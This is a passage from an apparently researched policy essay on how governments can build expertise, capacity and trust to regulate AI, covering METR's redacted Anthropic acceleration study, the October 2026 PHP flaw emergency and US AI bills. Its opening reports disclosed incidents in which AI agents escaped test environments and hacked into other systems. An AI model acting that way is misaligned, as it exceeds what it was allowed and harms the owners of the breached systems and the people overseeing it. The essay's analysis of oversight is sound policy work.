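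The Commission may soon put these powers to a serious test. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked into other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

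The EU's AI Act may not cover what happened, because these agents broke into other systems during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this kind of testing falls under the exemption for research. However, the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks that arise from development. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers begin only when a company releases a model.

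The case also shows how much the Commission depends on the companies it regulates. It knew what to ask about because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed the incidents. A firm that kept quiet might have avoided the questions, at least for a time.

### What Anthropic let outsiders see

Regulators need to know a danger exists before they can ask good questions about it. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit research group, studied whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's next models. The answer matters to governments because faster progress would leave them less time to prepare for new abilities.

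Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

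METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One index of test scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

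*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports further reasons for caution. The acceleration may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent improvement look larger. METR was more confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the result.

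Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

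Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, because publishing the details might worsen the risk METR was studying, but it only justifies withholding them from the public and competitors. A government body could read the details in confidence, as bank supervisors read loan information that banks do not publish.

An earlier document shows what a government can miss if it reads only what a company publishes. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's main estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure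 above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.

The public statement may have been true, but it was misleading because a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

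Some commentators think the hidden evidence must be even more worrying. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish, and he wants Congress to force Anthropic to hand over the full report. That interpretation may be right, but METR warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

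Trust therefore matters here in a way that opinion surveys do not measure. Governments without access to the evidence have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to trust that the data Anthropic gave it was accurate and complete enough. METR's independence is limited because Anthropic invited it in and controlled which confidential details it could publish. Still, without that invitation, outsiders would have known only what Anthropic chose to tell them.

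If AI progress is twice as fast as before, as estimated, slow lawmaking becomes a bigger problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026, more than five years later. A law that took equally long would have to anticipate as much change as more than ten years brought at the earlier pace.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

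Governments have already had to respond to one danger that AI helped uncover. In October 2026, researchers revealed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server.

Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reports that the underlying flaws had existed for decades. The security company Wiz, one of several organisations credited with the discovery, said that exploiting them took an exceptionally complex chain of steps, close to the limit of what human researchers could manage. Advanced AI models made it much easier. Expertise mattered most in discovering the flaws, and it came mainly from private companies and their AI models.

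Before announcing the flaws, Wiz worked with the PHP team, OpenAI and the security firm Calif to measure the problem and check the fixes. Security researchers normally keep a serious flaw secret until a fix is ready, because an announcement would also help attackers find it. This requires trust only among the few organisations that know about the flaw.

TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws got out before the fix was ready. The leak shortened the head start that secrecy had given defenders, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to find the flaws and exploit them faster than website operators could respond.

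The PHP team brought the release of its emergency fix forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October (AiSeek, *PHP Team Issues Patches for Two Critical 9.2 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Writing and checking the fix took expertise, but getting it onto millions of servers depended on capacity, because each operator had to install the update. The oldest affected versions of PHP had no direct fix, so an operator using one of them might have to rewrite part of a website before moving to a newer version.

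Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking attempts to exploit the flaws at 03:02 UTC, about 11 hours before the official release. It could therefore give its customers some protection before they had done anything themselves. Operators without such a service depended on their own staff.

Governments mostly gave advice. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to list all their PHP systems and update them immediately, starting with those connected to the internet. This is simple for organisations that know what software they run, but others may miss a forgotten server, much as Peru struggled to send money to people missing from its records.

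Some operators restricted their websites before they knew whether attackers would reach them. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. AiSeek's *PHP Releases Emergency Fixes on Oct. 21 for 2 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that several services in Japan also suspended operations or began emergency maintenance.

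These operators accepted a certain loss to avoid a possible one, so they must have trusted the warnings to some extent. But they had less reason to free-ride than people asked to stay at home during a pandemic. The owner of a hacked server usually suffers much of the damage, so updating a server is more like getting vaccinated. Public trust in government hardly mattered, because most people only had to put up with unavailable websites.

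Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws after the announcement, according to AiSeek. By 26 October, SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, which Wiz's researchers had thought likely.

The quick response may have prevented a disaster, but the flaws may also have been harder to exploit than people feared, because the danger depended partly on how each server was set up. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, since attackers often install a hidden way back in and use it later. We can't know what would have happened if the websites had stayed online, so we can't say how many attacks the precautions prevented or whether they were worth the disruption.

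The defenders were also lucky that criminals did not find the flaws first. Otherwise, the PHP team would have had no time to prepare a fix in secret and might have learned of the flaws only when the attacks began.

Much of the response relied on arrangements that predate advanced AI, such as national cybersecurity agencies and the custom of keeping flaws secret until a fix is ready. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' view that governments respond better when they can use existing institutions. The World Internet Conference counted general cybersecurity rules only if they specifically addressed AI, so its assessment probably understates how well some countries could handle such an emergency.

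## How governments can build capacity and trust for AI

Much of what helped in the PHP emergency had existed for years, so a government that wants similar help in the next emergency has to build it in advance. People who emphasize expertise, capacity or trust would each build something different first.

### What to pay for first

Supporters of expertise would start by hiring engineers and setting up a laboratory to test models. A law against releasing dangerous models achieves little if nobody in government can tell whether a model is dangerous. Government specialists can also give ministers information that companies have little reason to volunteer. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham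 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

A supporter of administrative capacity would start with laws that let the government demand information and stop a model, and a plan that states who decides in an emergency. Without these, good warnings can go unused, as they did at Fukushima and in Britain in February 2020. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations made a similar argument in a letter to Senate leaders. They welcomed AI companies' voluntary openness but pointed out that the companies decide how much to disclose.

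A government that prioritizes trust could start by making its AI regulator open and independent and giving the public a say. Safety rules will probably last only if the supporters of every large party accept the body that enforces them. *Bridging public trust in AI* (Scott, 2025) compares public trust to a bridge that needs maintenance and is hard to rebuild after it collapses. Its example is a New York City chatbot that gave people wrong legal and health advice, after which confidence in the service fell and more people asked for human help. Because the chatbot was a public service, its failure shows little about trust in a regulator.

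Governments should give an AI agency technical staff and the power to demand information at the same time. Engineers without that power see only what a company chooses to show them, and an agency that can demand files learns little from them if none of its staff understand them. Independence and openness cost much less, but they are hard to add after the public has watched a regulator defend its industry for years.

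### Hiring specialists

Higher pay attracts better staff, at least for ordinary public jobs. When the Mexican government recruited community development workers in 2011, it offered 5,000 pesos a month at some randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at the others. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, found that the higher salary drew applicants who did better on tests of ability and were no less committed to public service. It also led a larger share of those offered the job to accept it.

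The pay gap is much wider for AI specialists. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, and the leading AI companies pay several times that. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would have let the government's testing centre pay technical experts above the scale. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the draft also authorised $100 million a year for the centre. Half of that would cover 100 specialists at $500,000 each.

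Money alone may not keep staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* mentions two recent departures from the centre, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and describes the centre as sidelined and short of resources and talent. Britain took about two years to build a team of more than 100 technical staff, with generous funding and strong support from ministers.

### Disclosure, incident reports and exercises

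Compulsory disclosure can change what companies do even when the facts are already public. Since 2010, publicly traded American companies have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the mine regulator already published the same records online. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines the law did not affect. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at almost no cost to the government, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

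Disclosure can also start quickly. California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that before releasing a model, developers must publish a summary of its abilities and of their risk assessments.

Anybody can count injuries and compare two mines, but a company's description of its own AI risks is much harder to check, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" showed. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, companies could redact what they publish, but the regulator would receive an unredacted copy. That would be an improvement only if the regulator employs people who can judge the full text.

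People are more likely to report incidents when they feel safe doing so. In 2001 Denmark promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported a mistake within 72 hours. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), guidance from an international aviation safety network, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows that the earlier figures had missed nearly all mistakes, but not that flying became safer, since accidents were already too rare in such a small country to detect a change.

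California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July FRONTIER Act shortened the 15-day deadline in an earlier draft to 72 hours, and that three of the bill's four kinds of incident do not require harm. A company would have to report losing control of a model, for instance, even if nobody got hurt. This is sensible because near misses are far more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults.

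American lawmakers rely more on punishment than Denmark did. The July bill would fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day. Fining companies for hiding an incident encourages them to report it, but they have a reason to stay silent if they could be fined or sued over the incident itself. The SAFE AI Act, another of the bills, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but their lawyers may advise them to write down as little as possible unless the law keeps incident reports out of court.

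Emergency exercises are cheap, and officials can organise one in a few months, but an exercise does little good if nobody fixes the problems it exposes. In October 2016 about 950 British officials and health workers spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. It exposed serious gaps, including in social care, but by June 2020 the government had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations. This lack of follow-up may be why practising a plan was such a weak predictor of deaths in Ledesma and colleagues' data. An exercise for AI should therefore come with a budget for fixing the problems it finds and a named official who has to report publicly on progress.

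### Candour and its price

Health authorities often fear that people will refuse a vaccine if they hear about its drawbacks. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. They showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others were specific about either the vaccine's good features or its bad ones.

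People who read about a vaccine's bad features were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An agency that expects to need the public's cooperation again therefore has good reason to disclose the bad features, even if fewer people get vaccinated now.

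The experiment measured what people said straight after reading a short text, so it could not show whether the extra trust would last or survive a campaign by opponents who quoted the bad features. Some of the result may still apply to AI, because a regulator that admits what its tests cannot detect will lose less credibility when something goes wrong. But unlike describing a vaccine's side effects, describing how to get past a model's safeguards might make the problem worse, so an AI regulator will sometimes have to keep a danger secret, at least until companies have fixed it.

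### Having a say

The OECD's late-2023 survey on the drivers of trust in public institutions, which covered nearly 60,000 people in 30 countries, found that 39% had high or moderately high trust in their national government. The share was 69% among people who felt they had a say in what the government does and 22% among those who felt they had none. This 47-point gap was much larger than any difference by age, income or education.

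People's experience of everyday services mattered more for their trust in the civil service, while their trust in the national government depended more on how they thought it handled difficult decisions, such as whether it used the best evidence and considered future generations. Only about four in ten expected the government to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately.

These are correlations, and the largest, the 47-point gap in trust between people who feel they have a say and people who don't, is the most doubtful as evidence of cause and effect. People whose party is in power will tend both to trust the government and to feel that it listens, so giving people a say may raise trust by much less than 47 points.

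Citizens' assemblies are the best-known way for governments to try to build public trust. Organisers choose members by lottery to resemble the population, and the members hear from experts and agree on recommendations. Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020 and cost about £520,000. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in 2018. The assembly helped politicians address a question they had avoided for decades, though voters might have approved the change without it.

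An assembly can also damage trust if the government doesn't act on its proposals. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without a filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. Its members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work. An assembly on AI could usefully decide how much risk is worth accepting for faster medical research, since experts have no special authority on that question, but it could not decide whether a particular model is dangerous. An assembly of a hundred people also cannot raise trust across a whole country unless the rest of the public hears about its work and sees the government act on it.

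### Independence

Independence can make an institution more credible almost at once. In May 1997 the British government announced that the Bank of England, instead of ministers, would set interest rates. Investors' expectations of long-term inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point soon afterwards, before the Bank could prove itself. The change cost almost nothing because the Bank already had the staff and data. Creating a new body takes longer. The Food Standards Agency, for example, opened four years after the BSE announcement that led to it.

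The Bank also had a numerical target, and the public could see every month whether it was succeeding. An AI regulator has no such target, so voters could not easily tell whether it was doing well or was too cautious, too lax or just lucky. An independent regulator would therefore have to publish the reasons for its decisions.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table's last column shows what each would most need to work.

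| Proposal | What it would create | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Checks by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Auditors who stay honest and a regulator able to supervise them |
| MONITOR Act | A licence that a model needs before release, with checks by independent organisations | Officials who can judge the auditors' findings quickly |
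| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, binding standards and liability for harm | Enough government engineers to test every advanced model |

The bills provide much more legal power than means to use it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July version for creating the regulator's head in a single line of definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the main rules, and would also license auditors and review incident reports. Yet the bill authorised no budget or special pay, although the earlier draft had included both. A separate bill could help by putting the existing testing centre into law and authorising its funding. A House committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

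Staff shortages can make a legal requirement ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for compulsory government tests under which a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. Suppose each test takes one team 30 days, the deadline is 30 days, and the agency has two teams. If five companies submit a model in the same month, three of the models could be released untested. Under the MONITOR Act's licence, slow reviews would instead delay every model, including the safe ones, and companies would press officials to approve more with less scrutiny.

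The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that only about five companies work at this scale, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and again before release, covering the period that Europe's law may miss. But the Act would also need the most public employees with the scarcest skills.

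The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Bipartisan support matters for trust because Americans' confidence in AI regulation depends so much on who is president. But one Republican sponsor would not protect the regulator's budget from a hostile Congress.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants G20 members to agree. He wants people to be able to tell when an AI system goes wrong and step in, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks. He also wants the public to have good reason to believe that AI does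 more good than harm.

The plan would create shared standards and draws on Britain's greatest strength, the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Burnham has offered that expertise to other countries, so a country that cannot hire 100 specialists could borrow some. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which should make it clearer who decides in an emergency. The November budget added £500 million, but this has to cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as model testing.

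The Compact assumes that governments can legally require developers to give independent experts access for checks. It works only where they have that power, and Britain's own institute still depends on the companies' consent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. This order makes some sense, because most of the companies are American and a British law alone could drive them to release models elsewhere. But it also means that Britain will ask other governments to accept duties it has not yet imposed itself.

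The Compact also assumes trust between governments. The G20 includes both China and the United States, so a promise to report incidents quickly, like the one in the treaty adopted after Chernobyl, looks more achievable than inspections.

### Abuse and capture

A government could use the power to stop a dangerous model against a company it dislikes. The United States has come close enough to this to make the worry reasonable. The Office of Rep. Lieu says that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress from both parties asked what standards and evidence the government had used to impose export controls on advanced AI. The Hill reports that President Trump, in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's use of AI, ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's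 technology. Both decisions may have been defensible, but a company in such a dispute could easily suspect that a safety order was a punishment.

These events are also an argument for a proper law, because officials without one will use whatever older power is available. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the limits in the July FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need written reasons, last 90 days and require fresh findings for renewal. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, which would rule out using export law, at least for that purpose.

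Capture is harder to prevent by legal procedure, because a captured regulator does not act. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Britain's agriculture ministry had the same conflict of interest over BSE. Companies also try to shape the rules before a regulator exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Hashim thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now.

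The auditors are another weak point, because under the July FRONTIER Act each of the largest developers would hire its own independent verification organisation, and one that found too many faults might lose its customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem among 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

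The researchers chose half of the factories at random, assigned auditors to them, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could copy the random assignment and central fund at little cost. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two competent teams can test the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. Under the July bill, Congress's own auditor would instead report each year on whether the verification organisations remain independent, which would record any loss of independence but not prevent it.

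State laws provide some protection if a company captures the federal regulator, because the company would still face regulation by California. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on AI audits and incident reports, but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

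### Can institutions keep up?

Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, AI would change as much in that time as it once did in three years, and the rules could be out of date by the time they take effect.

Legislators can reduce the problem by letting the regulator update the details. The July FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, does this badly because it lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods produced an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations than that, legislators would have to pass a new law to cover it.

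Governments can also act quickly. A White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, without waiting for any of the bills to pass. But fast executive action has the fewest safeguards against abuse, and the next president can reverse it just as quickly.

In *Learning as infrastructure*, Ballesteros (2025) recommends that governments train officials continuously instead of sending them on occasional courses, and praises Singapore for making an AI course compulsory for all public servants. This training would help officials buy and use AI sensibly, but it is less likely to teach them to find a hidden fault in an advanced model. Ballesteros offers no evidence that such training has improved regulation.

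The SAFE AI Act instead lets the regulator slow AI down. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or require people to keep a set level of control over AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a limit would give institutions time to catch up, but officials would have to measure how fast a model's abilities were growing. METR could estimate this only within a wide range after two and a half months inside one company. American limits would also not bind Chinese developers.

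The Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, so the commerce secretary could halt a model long before most of the system for testing models was in place. Until that system was ready, the secretary would probably have to rely on the existing testing centre, or on the companies themselves, to know when to use the powers.
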